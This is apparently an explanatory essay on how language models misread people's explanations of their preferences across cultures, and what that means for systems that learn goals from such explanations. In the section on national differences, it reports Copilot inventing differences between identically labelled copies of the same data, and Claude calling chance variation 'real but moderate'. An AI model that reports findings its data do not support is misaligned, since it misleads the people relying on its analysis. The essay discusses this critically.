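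In nearly every comparison, the models' answers varied less than those of the group's own members. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically fell into only about three. Raising GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random, didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4 started producing nonsense before its opinions became as varied as the humans'.

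An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for interpreting preferences. Suppose 70% of the women in a country who say "family comes first" mean their parents, and the rest mean their partner and children. A model with accurate background knowledge should start with a 70% probability that a woman who says this means her parents. But if nearly all the women the model simulates mean their parents, it might start at 98%. Now suppose one woman means her partner and children, and each of her further remarks is four times as likely from a woman who means that as from one who means her parents.

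| Further remarks | Probability of "parents", starting at 70% | Starting at 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 98% |
| 1 | 37% | 92% |
| 2 | 13% | 75% |
| 3 | 4% | 43% |

The model is right about what most women in her country mean, but it is overconfident, so she has to make three remarks instead of one before it favours the right reading.

Wang and colleagues also found that when models described life as a White, non-binary or visually impaired person, their answers were closer on most measures to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers. The result was most consistent for White people, so the problem doesn't affect only minorities. This finding fits the researchers' argument that outsiders write much of the text that mentions a group. Nationality may work the same way, since a Korean woman in Seoul has little reason to mention her nationality when she writes to her neighbours.

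When the prompt gave a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man", the answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants. Names helped less for White men and women. A name also only hints at a person's group, and may suggest the wrong one.

A model can also give a label too much weight in an answer where it is barely relevant. When GPT-4 gave an opinion on immigration in the role of someone with impaired vision, it talked about not being able to see crowds at the border. A model that interpreted explanations this way might attribute everything a Korean woman wants to her being Korean. Still, these models are from 2023 and were playing a role rather than interpreting what someone had written.

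### Stating an identity and hinting at it

Some people want a model to take their background into account. A Black student who mentions her race when asking about universities may be hoping to hear about historically Black colleges. But a student who only mentions volunteering for a charity in a Black neighbourhood may not be Black or want those suggestions.

Kantharuban and colleagues tested seven models using about 120,000 computer-generated requests for university or neighbourhood recommendations. In some requests, the user stated their race. In others, the user mentioned something people associate with a racial group, or wrote in a dialect. Stating a race had the largest effect, shifting recommendations towards places where more people of that race live or study. Mentioning an associated detail had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had little or none.

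The models' recommendations differed from where people actually live. When users said they were Black, Llama 3.1 70B recommended neighbourhoods containing only 7.8% of the Black residents of New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's recommendations covered more than half. Llama's recommendations therefore reduced a large and varied population to a few places.

The study doesn't show which users were better off, because no real person asked for the recommendations or rated them. A Black user might welcome a neighbourhood with many Black residents or not care about it at all. But the difference between statements and hints is useful for interpreting explanations. If the woman with the job offer says, "We're Korean, and I'm the eldest", she is presenting her background as part of her reason. The model can learn something about her from a Korean phone number, but she hasn't said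 that it has anything to do with her decision.

### National differences in identical answers

The simplest way to test what a label adds is to change it and keep the text the same. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in *Real signals or artificial stereotypes?*, tested Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, this way. He generated 2,000 short texts expressing emotions, labelled them "UK", and labelled an exact copy of them "US". He then shuffled all 4,000 and asked Copilot how the two countries differed. Copilot reported that people in both countries expressed similar emotions but differed in tone, intensity and wording.

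Next, Kucharski had a language model write 200 statements about career ambitions. He made five copies, labelled US, UK, France, Germany and Italy, and asked Copilot how the countries differed. It described national differences again. When he asked for more detail, Copilot ran a keyword analysis that gave identical results for every country, as it should have. It still went on to offer a finer breakdown, in which Italians were three times as likely as Britons to want a career in the arts, and Americans were 1.5 times as focused on business as the French.

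The Italian result looks like a stereotype, and Kucharski concludes that the model's preconceptions about each country could produce differences like these. *Don't Trust LLMs with Open-Ended Text Analysis* (Frailey, 2026) tested that explanation by replacing the country names in the same data with neutral labels such as "Country 1". Copilot still reported differences, describing one country's emotional language as vivid and metaphorical and the other's as more direct. It also reported differences in its "think deeper" mode. For the career data, it gave the numbered countries the flags for Canada, Brazil, Japan, Germany and South Africa.

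This weakens the claim that stereotypes alone were at work, because Copilot had no country names to base them on. The request itself is another cause, since asking how five countries differ implies that they do, and a model may invent differences to give a useful answer. Stereotypes could then determine which country gets which difference, so the rerun doesn't rule them out as the reason Copilot assigned the arts to Italians. The neutral labels also weren't completely neutral. The word "country" was apparently enough to make Copilot draw on real ones, so "Group A" would have been a better control.

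Repeated runs with the country names swapped would separate the two causes. If Copilot kept linking Italy with the arts whichever copy was labeled "Italy", the association would have to come from the name. If it linked the arts with a different country each time, it would just be making up differences.

Claude Opus 4.6 did much better on Frailey's copied data. It wrote and ran code to count the statements, found that they were identical for every country, and suggested that the data might be a test. But it could count duplicates without understanding what people said. Frailey then had Claude write 1,000 different responses, assigned them to five countries at random, and asked for another analysis. This time Claude reported "real but moderate" differences between the countries, although they were due to chance.

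If 20% of all responses mention helping others and each country has 200 responses, the highest and lowest countries will typically differ by six or seven percentage points by chance alone. A careful analyst would check whether chance could explain the gap before describing any country as more altruistic.

An assistant that interprets one person's explanation isn't comparing groups, so it may be less likely to look for differences between them. But a profile containing her nationality could have a similar effect by implying that her nationality must explain something.

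### When a correct average misleads

Suppose a survey asks women in one country to rate the importance of living near their parents from 0 to 10. Half are eldest daughters, who all answer 10, and half are younger daughters, who all answer 2, so the average is 6. A model that predicts 6 for each woman has the correct average but is off by four points for every one of them. It would recommend a job two hours away as a reasonable compromise, which is too far for the eldest daughters and needlessly close for the younger ones.

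In this example, the model can predict a woman's answer much better from "I'm the eldest" than from her nationality. If eldest daughters elsewhere would also answer 10, her nationality adds nothing more. If they would answer 4, the model needs both facts, because being the eldest means something different in her country. Real populations don't divide this neatly, but most of the variation in cultural values lies within countries, so facts like this will often matter more than nationality.

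Bayes' rule shows where a label can add information to an explanation:

P(goal | words, group) ∝ P(words | goal, group) × P(goal | group)

The last term is the starting estimate. A correct label improves it on average, and this helps most when the person has said very little. In the job example, suppose the label raises the starting estimate for duty to parents from 10% to 90%, a difference of 80 percentage points before she explains anything. After she makes three remarks that are each four times as likely from someone with that goal as from someone without it, the model's estimate is 88% without the label and 99.8% with it, a difference of only about 12 points.

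The other term is how likely people in her group are to use certain words for a given goal. A label can stay useful here no matter how much she says. If willing and reluctant speakers in her community are equally likely to say "I have to stay", the label could keep the model from treating the phrase as evidence of whether she wants to stay. That would be a good reason to mention her background, because it would help the model interpret her words rather than guess what she wants before she speaks.

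Most of the evidence for cultural prompting concerns predicting what people in a country think or do. It includes Tao and colleagues' surveys and the better advice that models gave in CultureLens when the prompt named a country. A model could make those predictions well and still misinterpret "I have to", which means something different in Mysore than in Chicago. The small and erratic changes in what models called "evening" or "a few" suggest that models may miss such differences in meaning.

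### Scoring readings with and without the label

To test whether a label helps, researchers could have a model interpret the same explanations with and without the speaker's country, and score both interpretations against what the speakers say they meant. The speakers would have to record their meaning before seeing the model's interpretations, which might otherwise influence them. Since the explanations stay the same, any consistent change in the interpretations would come from the label.

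Kucharski's and Frailey's tests suggest two further versions. One would give the model the wrong country for the speaker. If a Korean woman's explanation gets a typical Brazilian reading when the label is "Brazil", the model is giving the label more weight than her words. The other would use an uninformative label, such as "Group A", to measure how much the reading changes just because the prompt mentions a group.

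The results should be separate for people whose goals are common in their country and people whose goals are rare there. With invented numbers, the overall score could look like this:

| Speakers | Share of the sample | Correct without the label | Correct with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal common in their country | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Goal rare in their country | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Everyone | 100% | 60% | 70% |

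A developer who looked only at the bottom row would add the label, and the model would then misread 70% of the people with unusual goals, up from 40%.

If the label corrected 12% of the readings and spoiled 6%, about 390 speakers would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the overall benefit. To measure the harm to people with rare goals, the researchers would have to recruit them deliberately, since a random sample of that size would contain few of them. The researchers should also cut some explanations to their first sentence. If the label helps with one sentence but not with the full explanation, it is only improving the starting estimate, and an assistant could get the same benefit by letting the woman finish.

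## What misreading does to methods that learn goals from explanations

A system that learns goals from explanations keeps using its interpretation of what a speaker said after the conversation ends, in situations the speaker never discussed. A wrong interpretation can stay hidden for a long time, because a wrong goal often leads to the same choices as the right one until circumstances change. Developers can measure misreadings across a group and correct the totals, but correcting the interpretation of one person usually requires checking with that person. The evidence on how to do this comes mostly from English-speaking internet users and university students.

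### From a remark to a score

Many of these systems describe each option by its features and score it with a weighted sum:

score = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

The weights represent how much the person cares about each feature, and the learner revises them after every remark. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a game in which a player steers a robot to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. The player can't see what the shapes are worth, but a human teacher can, and comments after each round. The researchers first had 104 pairs of people play, then replaced the player with three programs, which had to infer from the comments what each kind of shape was worth.

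A program needs background knowledge to decide which features a comment is about. "Good job" refers to everything the robot has just collected, "top left would have been better" to the shapes in that corner, and "pink circles" only to pink circles. The researchers supplied this knowledge partly by hand for two of the programs, including synonyms for each colour. Nobody can write such a list for "family comes first", which could mean the woman's parents or her partner and children.

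The program must also decide whether a comment counts for or against those features, and how much. One of the programs, which the researchers call "pragmatic", treated a neutral mention as praise, because teachers often wrote just "pink circles" when they meant that pink circles were good. It also trusted each comment almost completely. It began with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 25, gave a neutral mention a strength of 15, and assumed that comments had a noise variance of only 0.5. After one mention of pink circles, its estimate of their value was therefore

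15 × 25 / (25 + 0.5) = 14.7

although no shape was worth more than 10. A learner this trusting would need only one misread "I have to stay" to conclude that the woman resents staying.

The pragmatic program also lowered its estimate for every feature that the teacher hadn't mentioned, on the assumption that people mention what matters. With human teachers, it scored 42.8% of the maximum, compared with 34.7% for a version without the two rules. Human players scored 44.3%, helped by a running score that the programs didn't have.

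The rule about silence works in this game because the teacher knows that the player doesn't know what the shapes are worth. But people who explain their own lives often leave out what everyone around them takes for granted. Each time the woman explained something else, a learner using this rule would give less weight to living near her parents. The rule improves the learner's average performance, but it would make the learner's reading of her worse the more she explained.

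The third program was a small neural network that had learned from the human pairs' games. Comments that described a feature as bad were rare in those games, and the network mishandled them. A model could similarly mishandle explanations from people whose way of explaining themselves is rare in its training data.

Finally, the learner has to decide how far to generalize. Suppose a traveller says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight is also the expensive one. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, point out that the choice alone suggests a liking for JetBlue, for expensive flights or for both, while the wording suggests that JetBlue was what mattered. Their learner treats a remark as partly a request for a particular flight and partly a description of lasting preferences:

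P(words | preferences, flights) = α × P(request | preferences, flights) + (1 − α) × P(description | preferences)

If α is 1, the learner uses the wording only to infer which flight the traveller wants. In a flight-booking game with real people's messages, the full model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that use language only to pick a flight.

The woman's explanation, "My brother is abroad," is a reason to stay near her parents only until he comes back. A learner with one fixed set of weights can't represent this unless her brother's whereabouts are among its features. Otherwise, it will treat her as someone who either always or never wants to live near her parents.

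### A language model as the interpreter

In more recent systems, a language model makes many of these decisions. In *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024), people watched pairs of short videos of a simulated robot moving through a corridor, picked the one they preferred and could write down why. GPT-4 received the reason, a short description of the robot's task and a list of three features (distance to the goal, distance to people, and speed). For each feature mentioned in the reason, GPT-4 reported whether the person thought the robot had behaved well and whether the feature's value was high or low. The system then found the part of the preferred video where that value was highest or lowest, and raised or lowered the reward for that behavior.

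The reasons made learning more effective. With 400 comparisons from 20 people for each method, the robot trained with reasons levelled off at a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the robot trained on choices alone. But GPT-4 often misread the reasons. It agreed with a human labeller 86% of the time on which features a reason was about, 77% on whether the person approved, and 80% on whether the value was high or low. In 11.5% of cases, it reported a feature that the person hadn't mentioned.

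Some of these mistakes may be harmless. One participant preferred a video because the robot "moved at a slower pace", and GPT-4 recorded that the participant disapproved of high speed. That misdescribes the video, but the robot still learns that going fast is bad.

GPT-4 received a description of the robot's task along with the person's words, and most of its wrong readings fit that description. This probably did little harm here, since the participants also wanted the robot to reach its goal. But a model's cultural default could influence its readings in the same way.

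The list of features also limits what anyone can teach the robot. Someone might prefer a video because the robot let an older person pass first. GPT-4 would have to ignore this reason or record it as a preference about distance, the most similar feature on the list.

### The job on the coast

A single misread remark can lead to a wrong choice much later. Suppose an assistant scores the woman's options on three features: higher pay, living near her parents, and keeping her partner and children settled. An option gets 1 for each feature it has and 0 for each it lacks. Her true weights are 2 for pay, 5 for her parents, and 1 for her partner and children (these numbers are invented). The assistant misreads "family comes first" and learns weights of 2 for pay, 1 for her parents, and 5 for her partner and children.

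| Option | Score with her true weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Take the better-paid job in the city | 2 | 2 |
| Stay where she is | 6 | 6 |
| After her parents move: take a job near them, at her present pay | 5 | 1 |
| After her parents move: stay where she is | 1 | 5 |

The two sets of scores are identical for the decision she explained, so she could check the assistant's prediction and find nothing wrong. The error has no effect until her parents retire to the coast. The assistant then hides a job she would want. She never sees the job, so she can't object, and the assistant gets no evidence of its mistake.

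Watching more of her choices might not help either. As long as her parents live nearby, staying is good for them and for her partner and children, so both sets of weights predict that she'll stay.

### Reasons that a model writes itself

A model can write explanations much faster than researchers can collect them from people. In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used explanations written by a model to build models that imitate the preferences of people in the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy. Their data came from Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons between chatbot answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected this set in those five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

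For each choice, Qwen 2.5, a small Alibaba model, received the question, one of the answers, whether the person had chosen or rejected that answer, and the person's ethnicity, age group, gender, education and political leaning. It then wrote five explanations of the decision, each with four to six steps and based on a different psychological theory. The theories cover personality traits, Hofstede's cultural dimensions, basic values, moral intuitions, and beliefs about what the world is like. The prompt required each explanation's conclusion to match the choice the person had actually made.

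The researchers then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 for each country to prefer the chosen answers, with Qwen's rationales as context. They didn't train the copies to reproduce the rationales, because many rationales fit any one choice. Each finished model writes its own rationale before it picks an answer.

The table shows how closely the simulated answers matched those of people in each country, averaged over tests of personality, cultural norms, values and morality. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

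| Country | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Trained without rationales | Trained with general rationales | Trained with rationales from the five theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.642 | 0.683 | 0.699 | 0.726 |
| India | 0.646 | 0.653 | 0.676 | 0.738 |
| Brazil | 0.592 | 0.588 | 0.600 | 0.618 |
| France | 0.634 | 0.613 | 0.632 | 0.647 |
| Italy | 0.643 | 0.590 | 0.610 | 0.703 |

The theories helped most in Italy and India. In Brazil and France, they improved on general rationales by less than 0.02, which could be chance. The models also predicted individual choices somewhat better than Gemini did, by about five percentage points for Brazilians and Indians on one benchmark.

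A rationale can improve predictions without being the person's actual reason. Dey and colleagues say this, calling the rationales plausible explanations and not "inferred ground truths about the user's inner states". Two raters judged how well each rationale in a sample applied its theory, but nobody asked the people who had made the choices whether the rationales matched their reasons.

In one of the printed examples, the question is how to keep to a routine with ADHD, and a young, very left-leaning Hispanic man prefers flexible advice to a fixed schedule. Qwen's explanation is that the schedule may be too individualistic for someone from his cultural background, and that the flexible advice suits his wish for personal autonomy. These reasons conflict, because the first treats him as a collectivist and the second as an individualist. He may simply have tried schedules before and found that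 they didn't work.

The theory of motives in this training data therefore comes partly from the psychologists and partly from Qwen, which selects a trait to explain each choice. The person supplies a profile and a choice, but no reason. If the woman with the job offer has the same profile as a colleague who stays for her partner and children, Qwen cannot tell them apart. It could give both women the same motive, and a model trained on the result would learn that motive from both.

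In Community Alignment, 44% of the annotations include people's own explanations of their choices. Comparing these explanations with Qwen's rationales, country by country, would show how often the rationales are right about people's motives and whose motives they get wrong.

### Correcting the totals for a group

A developer can audit a learner by comparing its readings with labels from local experts or from the speakers themselves. Suppose that 40% of the people in each of two groups hold a certain goal, such as duty to their parents. The model detects the goal in 85% of the people who hold it in group A but only 60% in group B. In both groups, it also wrongly reports the goal for 5% of the people who don't hold it. It will report these shares (all the numbers are invented):

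Group A: 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 37%

Group B: 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 27%

The groups seem to differ by ten points although they are the same. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this kind of error in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models' judgments:

true share = (reported share − false alarms) / (detection rate − false alarms)

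For group B, this gives (0.27 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.40, which is correct. The same calculation with group A's detection rate also gives 0.40.

The auditor has to measure the error rates separately for each group. With a single pooled detection rate of 72.5%, the formula would give 47% for group A and 33% for group B. The false gap would grow from 10 points to 15, and it would now look like a corrected result.

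To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 85% and 60% at the 5% significance level, a study needs roughly 46 people in each group whom experts have labelled as holding the goal. If 40% of people hold the goal, the experts have to label about 115 explanations per group to find that many. If only 5% hold it, they have to label about 920.

An accurate correction needs more labels than that. With 46 holders, the estimate of group B's detection rate has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the corrected share could be anywhere from 32% to 54%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a model's detection rate is only slightly higher than its false-positive rate, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

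The labelled explanations also have to resemble the ones the model will read. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that error rates from a sample chosen for convenience can make the correction wrong. Suppose the experts label only explanations from group B's English-speaking city dwellers, and the model detects the goal in 80% of those who hold it. The corrected share for group B would then be 29%, and most of the false gap would remain.

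Even a perfect correction fixes only the totals. Among 1,000 people in group B, 400 hold the goal. The model identifies 240 of them, misses 160, and wrongly attributes the goal to 30 other people. The correction tells the developer that 400 people hold the goal, but it doesn't identify the 160 among the 730 whom the model reports as not holding it. That may be enough for a researcher describing a population, but if the woman with the job offer is one of the 160, her assistant will keep hiding the job on the coast.

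The audit can at least show where to ask questions. About 22% of the people in group B whom the model classifies as lacking the goal actually hold it, compared with about 10% in group A.

### Asking the speaker

The obvious way to correct a model's misreading of one person is to ask that person a follow-up question. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) compared this with having people write out their preferences. They recruited 388 participants for three tasks: recommending articles, judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 questioned some participants for up to five minutes, then predicted their answers to new cases.

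Predictions based on GPT-4's questions were better than those based on people's own descriptions in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions helped in all three tasks, although the improvement for the bread question could be due to chance. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description. Their descriptions weren't always reliable. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

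These participants were English-speaking internet users and, for the email task, computer science students at American universities. The study doesn't show whether questions help people whom the model tends to misread. Questions may help them less, because the model also relies on its background knowledge to decide what to ask. If it interprets "family" as a partner and children, it might ask "Are you staying because of your children's school?", and the answer may not reveal that she meant her parents. "Whom do you mean by family?" would work much better. An open question like this can also bring up a goal that the model hasn't considered, though the model then has to interpret another explanation.

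Since a confident model may not ask at all, one solution is to have it ask whenever a mistake would be costly.

The best kind of question may also change during a conversation. In a user study for *When and How to Ask* (2026), people preferred questions about general attributes early on and questions about specific items later. A model might first ask the woman what matters to her in a job, then ask about one specific offer. Some people won't have a settled answer to either question, and *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that AI agents should help them form their preferences as well as report them.

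Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tried to do this with a longer dialogue. In one study, 21 people judged whether a simulated apple-picking agent was behaving respectfully. In another, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. Each participant explained their view of a few examples. GPT-3.5 then suggested which features they seemed to be relying on and others they might consider, and the participant responded.

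The dialogue improved predictions of people's later judgments from 59% to 68% for the apple picker and from 53% to 65% for the car. It took 16 to 18 minutes on average, which is a long time to spend on every preference but reasonable for a decision about where to live. In the car study, a simple statistical model trained on 30 of each person's own decisions did better, reaching 79%.

A risk that matters more for this subject is that the dialogue could lead people to adopt the model's reading when its suggestions come from skewed background knowledge. The woman might start describing her decision in terms of her children's school because the assistant keeps mentioning it. GPT-3.5's suggestions did change how several participants defined respect, though Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit because people refined their views. Li and colleagues saw no such effect from shorter questioning,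 but they compared how groups answered overall, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Blair and colleagues recruited participants for both of their studies from one Canadian university and call the sample relatively homogeneous.

### Acting before the reading is certain

A system can also limit the damage from a misreading by considering several readings at once. Lin and colleagues' learner assigns a probability to each possible set of preferences and updates these probabilities after every remark. In the game that supplied their data, the person playing the assistant could ask for another remark instead of guessing.

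This helps when one kind of mistake is much worse than another. Suppose that missing a job she wants is 50 times as bad for the woman as seeing an advertisement she doesn't want. The assistant should show her the job on the coast whenever the probability that she is staying for her parents is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. In the earlier example, the model's estimate of this probability started at 10% and fell to 5% after it misread three remarks. Both estimates are above 2%, so it would still show her the job, even though it would be wrong about her goal in both cases. She would also see a longer list of jobs, most of them irrelevant. The method doesn't help when the assistant has to commit to a single action, such as declining an offer on her behalf.

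Keeping several readings open also doesn't help if the right one isn't among them. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem in the answers that chatbots offer people to choose between. When models wrote four answers to an everyday question independently, only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. When the researchers asked for four answers that "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%. A developer could similarly ask a model for readings that differ as much as possible, although a request that produces varied answers may not produce varied readings.

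### Showing people what the model inferred

Showing people what the model has concluded about them and asking them to confirm it would catch many of the remaining errors. They would find plenty to correct even when the model is fairly accurate. In *GRAVITY* (2025), GPT-4o predicted whether people in the United States, Brazil, Japan and India would agree with statements about values, based on their ratings of ten statements. It was right 84% of the time on average. If errors are independent, a profile with ten such predictions will be completely correct for only about 17% of people. *AI and My Values* (2026) examines how people react to a picture of their values that a model has built from their own chats.

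If the assistant tries to confirm its reading by telling the woman, "You put family first", she will agree, because this is true under both readings. It should instead ask a question about a case where the readings lead to different choices, such as "If your parents moved to the coast, would you want to hear about jobs there?"

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*. They collected value questionnaires and responses to concrete situations from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The questionnaires only weakly predicted what people prioritized in a particular situation, and people with different priorities could give similar answers. Yao and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask for priorities explicitly. They also found that priorities were more alike across situations within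 the same community and topic, so an assistant might be able to reuse an answer about one family decision for another.

Some people may also confirm a wrong summary out of politeness, or because it sounds better than what they said. If people in some cultures do this more often, confirmation will work less well for them. None of these studies compares remedies between cultural groups, so adding a remedy could narrow or widen the gap in misreading.

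### Learning from local experts

Training a model on labels from local experts requires nothing extra from the speaker. This worked well for the small models trained on sociologists' codes in Bangladesh, but those models needed hundreds of labelled interviews for one population and one set of topics. In the audit example, raising group B's detection rate from 60% to 85% would correct the reading of 100 people in every 1,000. This would change what the assistant does for those people, whereas correcting the totals would not.

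The labels have to record what each speaker meant, though, and local experts can misjudge people who depart from local custom. If the experts assume that any daughter who stays is staying for her parents, the model will learn to misread the colleague who stays for her partner and children. Developers could reduce this risk by having speakers check a sample of the labels, which takes much less work than questioning every speaker.
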